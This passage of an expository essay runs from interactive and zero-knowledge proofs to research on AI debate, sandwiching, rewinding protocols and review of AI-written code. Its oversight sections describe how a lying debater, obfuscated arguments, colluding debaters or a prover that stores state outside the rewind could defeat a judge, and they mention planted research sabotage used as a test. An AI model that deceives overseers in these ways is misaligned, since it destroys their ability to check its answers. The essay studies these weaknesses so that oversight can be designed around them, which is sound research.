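5. She computes *g*(5, 7) herself. It is 5 + 2 × 5 × 7, or 75, so she accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 6. He can't send 4*X*, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so he has to send a false polynomial. The right-hand column shows one way he might continue.

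| | Claim of 4 (true) | Claim of 6 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 4*X* | 2 + 2*X* |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Value at the checker's 5 | 20 | 12 |
| Second message | 5 + 10*Y* | 5 + 2*Y* |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 5 + 7 = 12 |
| Value at the checker's 7 | 75 | 19 |
| *g*(5, 7), which she computes herself | 75, so she accepts | 75, so she rejects |

The liar's messages are consistent with each other, and only the last line exposes him. He could have escaped in two ways. The false polynomial 2 + 2*X* equals the true one, 4*X*, only at *X* = 1. If the checker had picked 1 instead of 5, the claim he had to prove next would have been true, and he could have told the truth for the rest of the test. The chance of that was 1 in 101, and if it fails he gets another 1 in 101 chance with *Y*. His chance of surviving is therefore 1/101 + (100/101) × (1/101),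 which is just under 2 per cent, and no other choice of lies improves it.

In general, if the polynomial has *v* variables, none raised to a power above *d*, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most *vd*/*p*. A large enough prime makes this bound as small as we like. With 100 variables, powers up to 3 and a prime near 2¹²⁸, which Thaler mentions as a common size, the bound is about 1 in 10³⁶. The sum then has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, more than 10³⁰, but the checker needs only 100 short exchanges and one evaluation of the polynomial.

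Such sums matter because they can express questions about logic. For two switches that are each 0 or 1, the polynomial *x* + *y* − *xy* is 1 if at least one switch is on and 0 if neither is. Its values over all four settings add up to 3, the number of settings that satisfy "*x* or *y*". Multiplication expresses "and", and 1 − *x* expresses "not". The claim that no setting of 100 switches satisfies a long list of conditions therefore becomes the claim that a certain sum is 0 (with a prime larger than the number of settings, so that no other total leaves remainder 0). Most complexity theorists expect that some true claims of this kind have no short certificate, but a checker can test them without one by asking the prover questions.

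### IP = PSPACE

Few people had expected this. Fortnow and Sipser had shown in the late 1980s that the usual methods of proof could not establish that interactive proofs cover such negative claims, and it seemed possible that interactive proofs were only a little stronger than certificates. According to a timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, the results that changed this view came within a month. On 27 November 1989 Nisan had a protocol with several provers, and on 13 December he, Lund, Karloff and Fortnow had one with a single prover. On 26 December Adi Shamir settled exactly which claims an interactive proof can establish.

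Shamir's theorem is that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes deciding who can force a win from a given position in Hex, on a board of any size. A list of good moves doesn't prove that White can force a win, because a winning strategy needs an answer to every reply, and a complete list may be astronomically long. By Shamir's theorem, Merlin could still convince Arthur, in a reasonable number of exchanges, that White can force a win.

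The checker needs both randomness and interaction for this, because the prover must commit to each answer before he learns the next question. Thaler explains that if the checker never tossed a coin, the prover could predict all her questions and write out his answers beforehand, and the written answers would be an ordinary certificate. Most researchers believe that if she tossed coins but never interacted with him, she could check little more than certificates allow.

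### Provers without magic

Merlin's powers make these results hard to use in practice. *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) points out that in the general construction behind Shamir's theorem, even an honest prover may need an impractically long time, including for problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly. A business that rents computing power only wants to check that the supplier ran its program correctly, without running the program again or greatly increasing the supplier's work.

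*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) describes a protocol for this in which the proof takes a reasonable time if the original computation does. The checker's time is only slightly more than proportional to the length of the input. The protocol treats the computation as layers of additions and multiplications. The prover states the final output, and a round of sum-check turns that claim into a claim about the layer before. Further rounds carry it back until it concerns only the input, which the checker has. The checker's work also grows with the number of layers, so the protocol suits computations that can do many steps in parallel.

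General-purpose protocols took a long time to become practical. According to Thaler, with a straightforward implementation of the early ones, the prover would have needed trillions of years even for a very short computation. By 2023 researchers had improved the protocols enough for use in public blockchains, though they still required a fair amount of computation, especially from the prover.

Many practical systems give a weaker guarantee. Thaler calls them arguments rather than proofs, because a prover with enough computing power to break a cryptographic code can get a false claim accepted. The checker therefore relies both on her coin flips and on the assumption that nobody has secretly found a fast way to break the code.

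### Conviction without insight

The colour-blind woman learns nothing about red or green from her friend's answers. She knows whether she swapped the balls, so each time he is right he tells her something she already knew. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff call a proof zero-knowledge if the checker, once she knew that the claim was true, could have produced a convincing record of the whole conversation without the prover. They compare the checker to a reporter deciding whether to ring a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could type out at home the same conversations she would have with him, she will learn nothing by calling.

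The definition has to cover checkers who break the rules. A woman who secretly brought out a third ball could use her friend's answers to learn which of the first two it matched. Similarly, in the test about squares, a dishonest checker could send numbers she chose herself and find out whether they are squares, which she may be unable to compute on her own. Goldwasser and her colleagues therefore designed a more complicated version that reveals essentially nothing, even to a dishonest checker.

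Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that every claim with a short certificate also has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. For example, a prover may claim that he can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. He randomly assigns one colour to each of three groups of countries, colours the map, and covers every country. The checker picks a border, and he uncovers the countries on either side. If they have the same colour, she rejects his claim. Otherwise, he shuffles the colours and they repeat the process.

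If three colours are not enough, he must either give two neighbouring countries the same colour or use a fourth. On a map with 100 borders, she has at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding the fault in each round, and about 1,400 rounds reduce his chance of escaping to below one in a million. If he is honest, she sees only two different colours picked at random in each round, which she could have picked herself. She can't combine what she sees in different rounds, because he shuffles the colours in between. On a computer, encryption replaces the covers.

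Any claim with a short certificate can be translated into a question about colouring with three colours, and "this theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines" is such a claim. A mathematician can therefore convince others that she has a proof without showing them any of it. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, says this gives them highly convincing evidence that the theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof, but "not a single additional bit of information about the proof". If OpenAI has a formal version of its unpublished Yang–Mills proof, it could in principle convince anyone who asked that it has one without revealing the proof.

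Poincaré's chess spectator follows the rules but not the game, though he at least sees the moves. Someone who has watched a zero-knowledge proof has no idea why the theorem is true and nothing from which to work it out. But she does not depend on the prover as Hardwig's layman depends on an expert, whose having good reasons to believe *p* is the layman's own reason to believe it. She believes *p* because she has watched the prover pass a test that almost nobody could pass if *p* were false, and this reason would be just as good if she knew he was a liar.

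The checker can't easily pass her conviction on to others. She could have written the record of the conversation herself, so a third person reading it has no reason to believe that the conversation took place. The same is true of a video of the colour-blind woman and her friend, who could have agreed on the answers beforehand. Thaler notes that ordinary written proofs don't have this weakness. Babai and Moran suggest letting a committee with at least one trustworthy member toss the coins. The usual remedy is the Fiat–Shamir transformation, in which the prover derives each question from his own earlier messages, using a scrambling function whose output he can't control. This produces a single document that anyone can check, but its soundness depends on a cryptographic assumption.

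### What a claim needs before anyone can test it this way

These methods work only if the claim is stated precisely, the prover cannot predict the checker's random choices, and the checker can do the last step alone.

Freivalds' test shows why the checker needs *unpredictable randomness*. A supplier who knew that the column would be (1, 0) could put any errors in the second column of *C* without being caught. So the checker should toss her coins only after she receives the answer. People outside computer science can often make their checks unpredictable too, as auditors do when they arrive unannounced.

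In the *last step*, the checker compares the prover's answers with the polynomial itself. Suppose she could not work out *g*(5, 7), and the prover had answered every question as if the polynomial were *x* + 3*xy*. He would have claimed a sum of 5, and his messages would all have been consistent. She would have expected the remainder 9 at the end and had no way to discover that the true value was 75. Cross-examination in court often lacks this last step. A barrister can ask surprising questions and catch a witness who contradicts himself, but a consistent false story will go undetected unless someone has independent evidence.

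Most claims in science, law and policy fail the first condition, a *precisely stated claim*. Babai and Moran put every claim in the form "*x* belongs to *L*", where *x* is a string of symbols that both parties have in full, and *L* is a set whose membership rule leaves nothing to judgement. "These two graphs are not isomorphic" has this form, but "This finding replicates" does not, because researchers can define successful replication in many ways, as Tyner and colleagues did. In Sally Clark's second appeal, the judges asked whether the new evidence might reasonably have changed the jury's decision, and no rule computes the answer from the trial record. If a minister says that a higher minimum wage would lead to job losses, people have to agree on whose jobs she means, over what period, and compared with what. They could write down a definition, but would then disagree about whether it captures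 what they were arguing about.

Scientists also lack the string *x*. Goldwasser and her colleagues remark that nature is a "public input" that physicists study. Anyone can look at nature, but nobody has a complete description of it to compute with. A physicist who wanted to finish testing the charm measurement without help would have to measure something, and would again rely on apparatus and colleagues.

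This method can test a few claims about the world, mostly claims that someone can tell things apart. The ear-print witness at Dallagher's trial could have taken the colour-blind woman's test. Someone would have tossed a coin each time to decide whether to show him two prints from the same ear or from different ears, and counted his correct answers. Twenty correct answers in a row would have been strong evidence that he could match prints of that quality, but would not have shown that the mark on the window was Dallagher's. If he had done no better than guessing over twenty pairs, that would have been a good reason to keep his testimony from the jury.

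Part of a scientific article can also meet all three conditions. The statement that a given program produces the article's numbers from a given dataset is a precise claim about a computation. To confirm it today, readers have to rerun the analysis, and the SCORE programme found that they usually can't get the data. An author could instead attach a proof that the program gives the stated result. A zero-knowledge proof would let her do this without releasing her patients' records. Readers would still have to trust her that the records are genuine and that the program measures what she says it does.

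## AI debate: can a weaker judge reach the right answer?

Few questions about law or policy are precise enough for an interactive proof. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed instead that two AI systems argue against each other, each trying to win over a human judge. The judge knows less than either system. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

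The three researchers meant debate mainly for training. Developers train many models by having people rate answers and then adjusting the model to produce answers that score well. If the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one, the model learns to produce answers that merely sound right. In debate training, the judge's verdicts replace the ratings, and after training the systems can answer without debating.

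### How a debate narrows a dispute

Two debaters, whom the paper calls Alice and Bob, each state an answer to a question. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.

Suppose the question is where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, rather than compare the two places in every respect. A debater loses by dropping the point and proposing Hawaii instead.

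In mathematics the narrowing can be exact. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below some huge limit, but a small limit shows the method. There are 18 primes below 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 19. At least one of them is therefore wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Half that Bob disputes |
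|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 63 |

Alice now has to defend the claim that 63 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 9. The judge has done six additions and one division. If Alice had given the true count, 18, Bob could still have disputed one half after another, but her answers would have been true down to the last number. A debate over the number of primes below 2¹⁰⁰ would take 100 splits, while a direct count would have to cover more than 10³⁰ numbers.

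In the sum-check protocol, the checker catches a lie by asking random questions, but this debate relies on Bob to expose it, so he has to know which of Alice's counts are false.

### Why perfect debaters could settle so much

Irving and colleagues study what debate could achieve in principle by replacing the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. On its own, the program can answer the questions in P. If Alice may show it one statement, it can also confirm yes answers to questions in NP, because her statement can be a certificate that the program can check.

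Bob's reply lets the judge settle claims that have no obvious certificate, such as the claim that Helsgaun's route through Sweden was the shortest. Alice would present the route, and Bob would win by presenting a shorter one. If Bob is a perfect debater and can't present one, no shorter route exists.

If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, where memory is limited but time is not. One way to see why is to halve a computation in the way that Bob and Alice halved the range of numbers:

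1. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* possible memory states. If it ever returns to one of them it will repeat itself for ever, so a computation that finishes takes at most about 2^*m* steps.
2. Alice states the result, and also what the memory contained halfway through.
3. Bob says which half contains a mistake, and Alice states what the memory contained in the middle of that half.
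4. After about *m* rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it.

A debate about a computation that would outlast the universe on a machine with 1,000 bits of memory therefore takes about 1,000 exchanges, after which the judge checks one step.

Interactive proofs reach PSPACE too, with a single untrusted prover. But *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this result does not carry over to computations that consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. The result relies on the sum-check protocol, which needs a polynomial for whatever it checks, and nobody can write one for human judgement. The debate result does carry over, because when a dispute comes down to one judgement, the judge can make it. But debate has to assume that one of the two debaters argues for the truth.

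### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Their theorem guarantees this only if the debaters never miss a winning argument and the judge is always right about the last step. They say experiments are needed to find out whether it holds for real systems and real people. They worry that judges might stick to what they already believe, and that in a dispute over a long proof, even the last small step might use concepts the judge has never met. The debaters also need evidence to show the judge, since they can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

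"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debates, two other programs saw the whole picture. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not falsify. The judge then sided with the honest debater 88.9 per cent of the time. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because in the debates the judge had to choose between two digits rather than ten, but the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best.

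The liar did much better when it didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, and the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent. Most successful lies passed off a digit as an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules allowed the debaters to reveal only pixels with ink in them. The honest debater therefore could not refute a false 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

### Sandwiching: testing an overseer against a known answer

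Researchers who test debate on harder questions need a way to tell whether the judge was right. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the results at the end.

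Bowman and colleagues used questions with published answers in place of experts. One group of participants answered multiple-choice questions from specialist exams. Another answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, too little time to read the story. Both groups worked alone and also while chatting with a language model. The researchers excluded one participant from each group who did better alone than the model did.

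| | Specialist exams | Long stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either the model or people alone, so an overseer can get more accurate answers from an unreliable system than the system gives by itself. Some participants cross-examined the model by asking about each option in a fresh conversation to see whether the answers agreed. But participants were also overconfident. When the researchers pooled their votes on the exam questions, only 81 per cent of the answers with the highest possible confidence, 99 per cent, were right. Participants even had an advantage that a real overseer would lack, because they saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked.

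### Debating a story that the judge cannot read

In the first trials of debate on such questions, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Another early study found a benefit with skilled human debaters, but it disappeared when GPT-4, an OpenAI model, replaced them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with language models.

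The experiment used hard questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds, while the judge saw only the question, the two answers and the debate. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. For comparison, they also tested consultancy, in which a single model argued for an answer it had been assigned, which was wrong half the time, and the judge questioned it.

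| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge would probably find most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancy. More persuasive models seem to help judges reach the right answer only when a persuasive opponent argues the other side. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

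The human judges also had a fair sense of when they might be wrong. When they only read a transcript, they were at least 75 per cent confident in their verdicts on 65 per cent of the questions, and 94 per cent of those verdicts were right. Letting them question the debaters did not make them more accurate.

The verified quotations served the same purpose as the last step of the sum-check protocol, where the checker evaluates the polynomial herself. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotations, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not have detected the invention. Researchers have kept using the hidden-text design. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) has both debaters argue each side in turn, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

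### Debate compared with simply answering

Khan and colleagues' judges were weaker than the debaters only because they couldn't see the story. A future overseer might see everything and still reason less well than the AI it oversees. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of weakness in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 questions from each of nine collections. Some collections included an article hidden from the judge, and others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued the cases, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

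Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat having the judge answer alone. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though every judge did best when it could read the article itself. On text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 had no statistically clear gain. The weakest judge did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself.

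Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy, which is another awkward result for the theory. Debaters need several rounds to narrow a dispute, so the step-by-step narrowing that makes debate so powerful in theory probably isn't what helped these judges. Kenton and colleagues suggest that debaters might use the extra rounds better if developers trained them to debate. Neither their team nor Khan's trained debaters on the judges' verdicts.

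Consultancy is also easy to beat when the adviser is wrong half the time, so Kenton and colleagues tested an adviser that argued for its own choice of answer, which was right for 84 per cent of the text questions with nothing hidden. The judges found it about equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When an opponent argued back, the judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. With 84 per cent of the choices right, each percentage point of accuracy lost on those cancels more than five points gained on the rest (84 ÷ 16 = 5.25). Overall, the opponent did not make the judges more accurate. Having an opponent could still make training safer, because a developer who rewards a model for convincing the judge would reward its mistakes less often.

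According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person who asks one model a question and then decides whether to accept the answer is in the same position as a judge in consultancy. Most AI use today takes this form. The paper also reports that in earlier consultancy experiments with people, many of the judges' errors happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

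### When the debaters outgrow the judge

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and the gap between debater and judge was modest. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how oversight changes as that gap grows. They rated models on the Elo scale used in chess, both for general ability and for skill in a particular role. A player with a lead of *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 400-point lead means winning ten games in eleven.

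On a set of questions designed to test truthfulness, the judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat as their ability increased. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither rating changed much. This is encouraging because it suggests that more capable debaters are not much harder to judge. A likely reason is that whatever makes a lying debater more persuasive also makes its opponent more persuasive.

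Engels and colleagues also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks one that is stronger still, and every check must succeed. With the best number of steps, they estimated a 51.7 per cent chance of success for debate across a gap of 400 points in general ability, and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for three other oversight games. A judge who picked a side in a debate at random would be right half the time, which makes debate's higher figure less impressive. The estimate also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

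### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the debate about primes, Bob always knew which half to dispute. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a debate can go wrong when the honest debater doesn't know which part to dispute, a problem researchers call obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater makes a long argument in which every step looks plausible, and the honest one can tell that the conclusion is false but can't find the mistake.

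Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob knows that she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice argues that the number has no factor between 2 and its square root. She splits this range in two and says that neither half contains a factor.

One of those statements is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factor lies. If he could choose correctly every time, he would find the factor in about 1,000 choices, but no known method can factor ordinary numbers of that size. So he has to guess, and he will almost certainly choose wrongly at some point. The debate then ends on a number that does not divide Alice's, the judge confirms this, and Alice wins without needing to know where the factor is either.

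Bob could win this debate by asking the judge to run the quick test. There may be no such test in an argument about whether a drug is safe or a policy will work. The judge also can't let Bob win just for saying there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say that about a sound argument too.

The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the factor. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a lie may take much less computation to construct than to locate.

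### Two ways to help the honest debater

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have designed two kinds of debate that demand less of the honest debater. In doubly-efficient debate, as Guan and colleagues note, the debaters no longer need unlimited computing power. This kind of debate applies to questions that a step-by-step procedure can settle in a feasible number of steps, some of which may be human judgements. In the simplest version, Alice carries out the procedure and writes down every step. Bob carries it out too, so he can point to the first step she got wrong, and the judge checks that step. Bob never has to do much more work than the procedure requires, even if Alice has far more computing power.

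For the 600-digit number, the debaters would have to use the quick test as their procedure rather than search for a factor. The method therefore assumes that a feasible procedure exists and that people can judge its steps. If a system reaches its conclusion by something like intuition, which it can't break down into such steps, Bob has no record to correct. When the human judgements are uncertain, the method also requires that small changes in their probabilities have only a limited effect on the result.

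Their other design, prover–estimator debate (2025), doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then disputes one of his estimates, and the debate continues with that claim. Bob can say that a factor is equally likely to be in either half of the range. Like a bookmaker who offers fair odds, he loses nothing on average unless Alice knows more than he does, and she doesn't know where the factor is.

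The three researchers showed that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that the conclusion does not depend on tiny differences in the estimates. Suppose that Alice has a sound argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary, and that Bob gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. Each estimate is off by only a thousandth, but if he treats the steps as independent, he will give the whole argument a chance of just 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. An honest Alice would need an argument that can survive such small errors, such as one with several separate lines of support, but many long proofs would not survive them.

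### Questioning one system again and again

Both designs still need a debater who argues for the truth, and a developer may have no AI system she trusts to do so. In 2026 Lijie Chen, Yael Kalai and Zoe Xi began work on protocols that use a single prover and don't assume that it is honest. Guan, Kalai, Rothblum and Xi then found a more efficient way to do this, which relies on the developer's ability to reset the model, something a court can't do to a witness. She can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask another, and the model has no memory of the first question.

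Their method applies to computations that draw on many separate judgements and are robust, meaning that the result stays the same even if up to some fraction ε of those judgements change. It has four steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation and fixes a record of it, including every judgement it used. The record is in a redundant format, so that a small part of it is enough to test the whole.
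2. The verifier asks random questions about the record, to check that the judgements in it really lead to the claimed result.
3. She picks a few of those judgements at random and makes them again herself.
4. Before each question about the record, she restores the prover to the moment at which it fixed that part of the record, so that no answer can depend on her other questions.

If the claimed result is false, a record that leads to it must contain more than a fraction ε of wrong judgements. The chance that *t* random checks miss all of them is at most (1 − ε)^*t*. With ε at 0.3, 80 checks would miss them all about once in 2.5 trillion times. The number of checks doesn't depend on how many judgements the computation used. After a one-time preparation, the verifier's time grows with the length of the question and the answer and with 1/ε, but hardly at all with the size of the computation.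 The prover's time is roughly proportional to that size.

Guan and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, in reference to the 2018 experiment. Each judgement came from a program that used six random pixels to decide whether they belonged to a given digit. The computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million of these judgements about one picture. The verifier typically needed only 74 to 80 judgements, whatever the size of the vote. Verification was faster than counting the votes directly only above about seven million judgements, and at the largest size it took about an eighth as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct count.

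As they concede, the verifier didn't need a prover for this task, because she could have estimated the majority herself from about as many random glimpses. The experiment measures the resources the protocol uses but doesn't show that it helps with a problem people can't solve alone. The protocol would be needed when a computation does something more complicated with the judgements, such as using early ones to decide what to ask next.

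The protocol also fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that could write to an outside file, or send a message to another system, might keep track of the verifier's questions. The robustness requirement also excludes many important cases. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws it has broken. If the evidence is one incriminating email, a single changed judgement reverses the answer, and 80 random checks would probably miss it.

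### When nobody knows the right answer

Every accuracy figure in the debate and sandwiching experiments comes from comparing the judge's verdict with an answer somebody already had, but scalable oversight is meant for questions nobody has the answer to. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that such methods are hard to verify because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that require them.

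Without an answer key, researchers can still measure things such as how often each debater wins, how confident the judges are, and whether the judges agree. None of these would reveal an argument that fools every judge. Khan and colleagues found that models which won more debates also led judges to the truth more often. But they needed the correct answers to find this connection, and it may not hold for subjects where no expert can check the results.

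The debaters defending wrong answers in these experiments may also have been unusually weak. Both Khan's and Kenton's teams used models that developers had trained to be honest, among other things, and then instructed some of them to defend a wrong answer. A system trained for a long time to win debates might find falsehoods that no opponent knows how to refute. A high score on stories with known answers would be poor evidence that this could not happen.

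One partial remedy is to use questions that will be answered later. Two AI systems could debate whether a lemma in one of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts is true, and a mathematician from another field could give a verdict. Researchers could then check the verdict once somebody had proved or refuted the lemma in Lean. Nobody would know the answer during the debate, so neither the judge nor the people who designed the test could steer towards it. The results would still cover only questions that some other method can eventually settle.

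## Code and research written by AI: review without reproduction

Software companies already accept more AI-written work than their employees can read closely. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites figures of 75 per cent or more from OpenAI and Google. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

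Most code and research written by AI has no formal statement that a proof assistant could check. A reviewer has to decide whether a code change does what the company wants, or whether an experiment supports its conclusion, usually without repeating the work.

### Twice as many changes, fewer readers

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or send back. After approval, the author merges it into the shared code. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert (undo) it.

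*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90 per cent of requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. AI may not explain the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that using AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

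The number of requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each person's load doubled. The company kept up mainly by using automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review containing a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Over the same period, the share of requests that developers merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts also fell slightly.

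Open-source projects show a similar lack of scrutiny. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers who owned little of the code got such requests approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that requests from AI agents merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents received more comments. At He's company, AI-written requests took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review than the same author's other requests of similar size. Agents' requests may merge faster in open-source projects because the agents get smaller and better-defined tasks there.

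### What a flat revert rate can hide

A team reverts a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change rather than patch it. The revert rate therefore depends on how many changes are faulty and how many of the faults people find.

Suppose 4 per cent of changes are faulty and the team reverts half of them, so the revert rate is 2 per cent. If the fault rate doubles to 8 per cent and the overworked team reverts only a quarter of the faulty changes, the revert rate is still 2 per cent. But with each developer making 21 changes a month before and 44 after, the number of faulty changes each leaves in the code rises from about 0.4 to 2.6 a month.

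These numbers are invented, and He and colleagues found no sign that quality had collapsed. If many changes had crashed the product, users would have complained even if no reviewer had looked, and the revert rate would probably have risen. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to fix a bug in the same part of the code than to add a new feature there. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and they warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

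The revert rate is an even poorer measure of the reviewers. It could have stayed flat because AI-written code improved while reviewing got worse, or because the reviewers had never caught many serious faults. The merge rate doesn't help either, since a lenient reviewer approves more code.

A company could test its reviewers directly by planting known faults and counting how many they catch. Bodkin and colleagues describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues, in which an AI laboratory directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether the laboratory's oversight systems detect the sabotage.

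### Research graded by people who had already done it

Faulty code may crash, but a poor piece of research can run perfectly, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for unusually well-qualified graders. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect shifts in the data given to a certain kind of model.

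An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model calls and additional computing power for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, which mean "reject" and "strong reject".

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of hours of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they dropped the most ambitious ideas after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data, and wrote up negative results. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example'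 fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures recurred.

The graders could judge these papers because they had spent months on the same questions, so they had already done much of the work of reproducing them. An ordinary conference reviewer may have only a few hours. Kirgis and colleagues recall that NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it had accepted.

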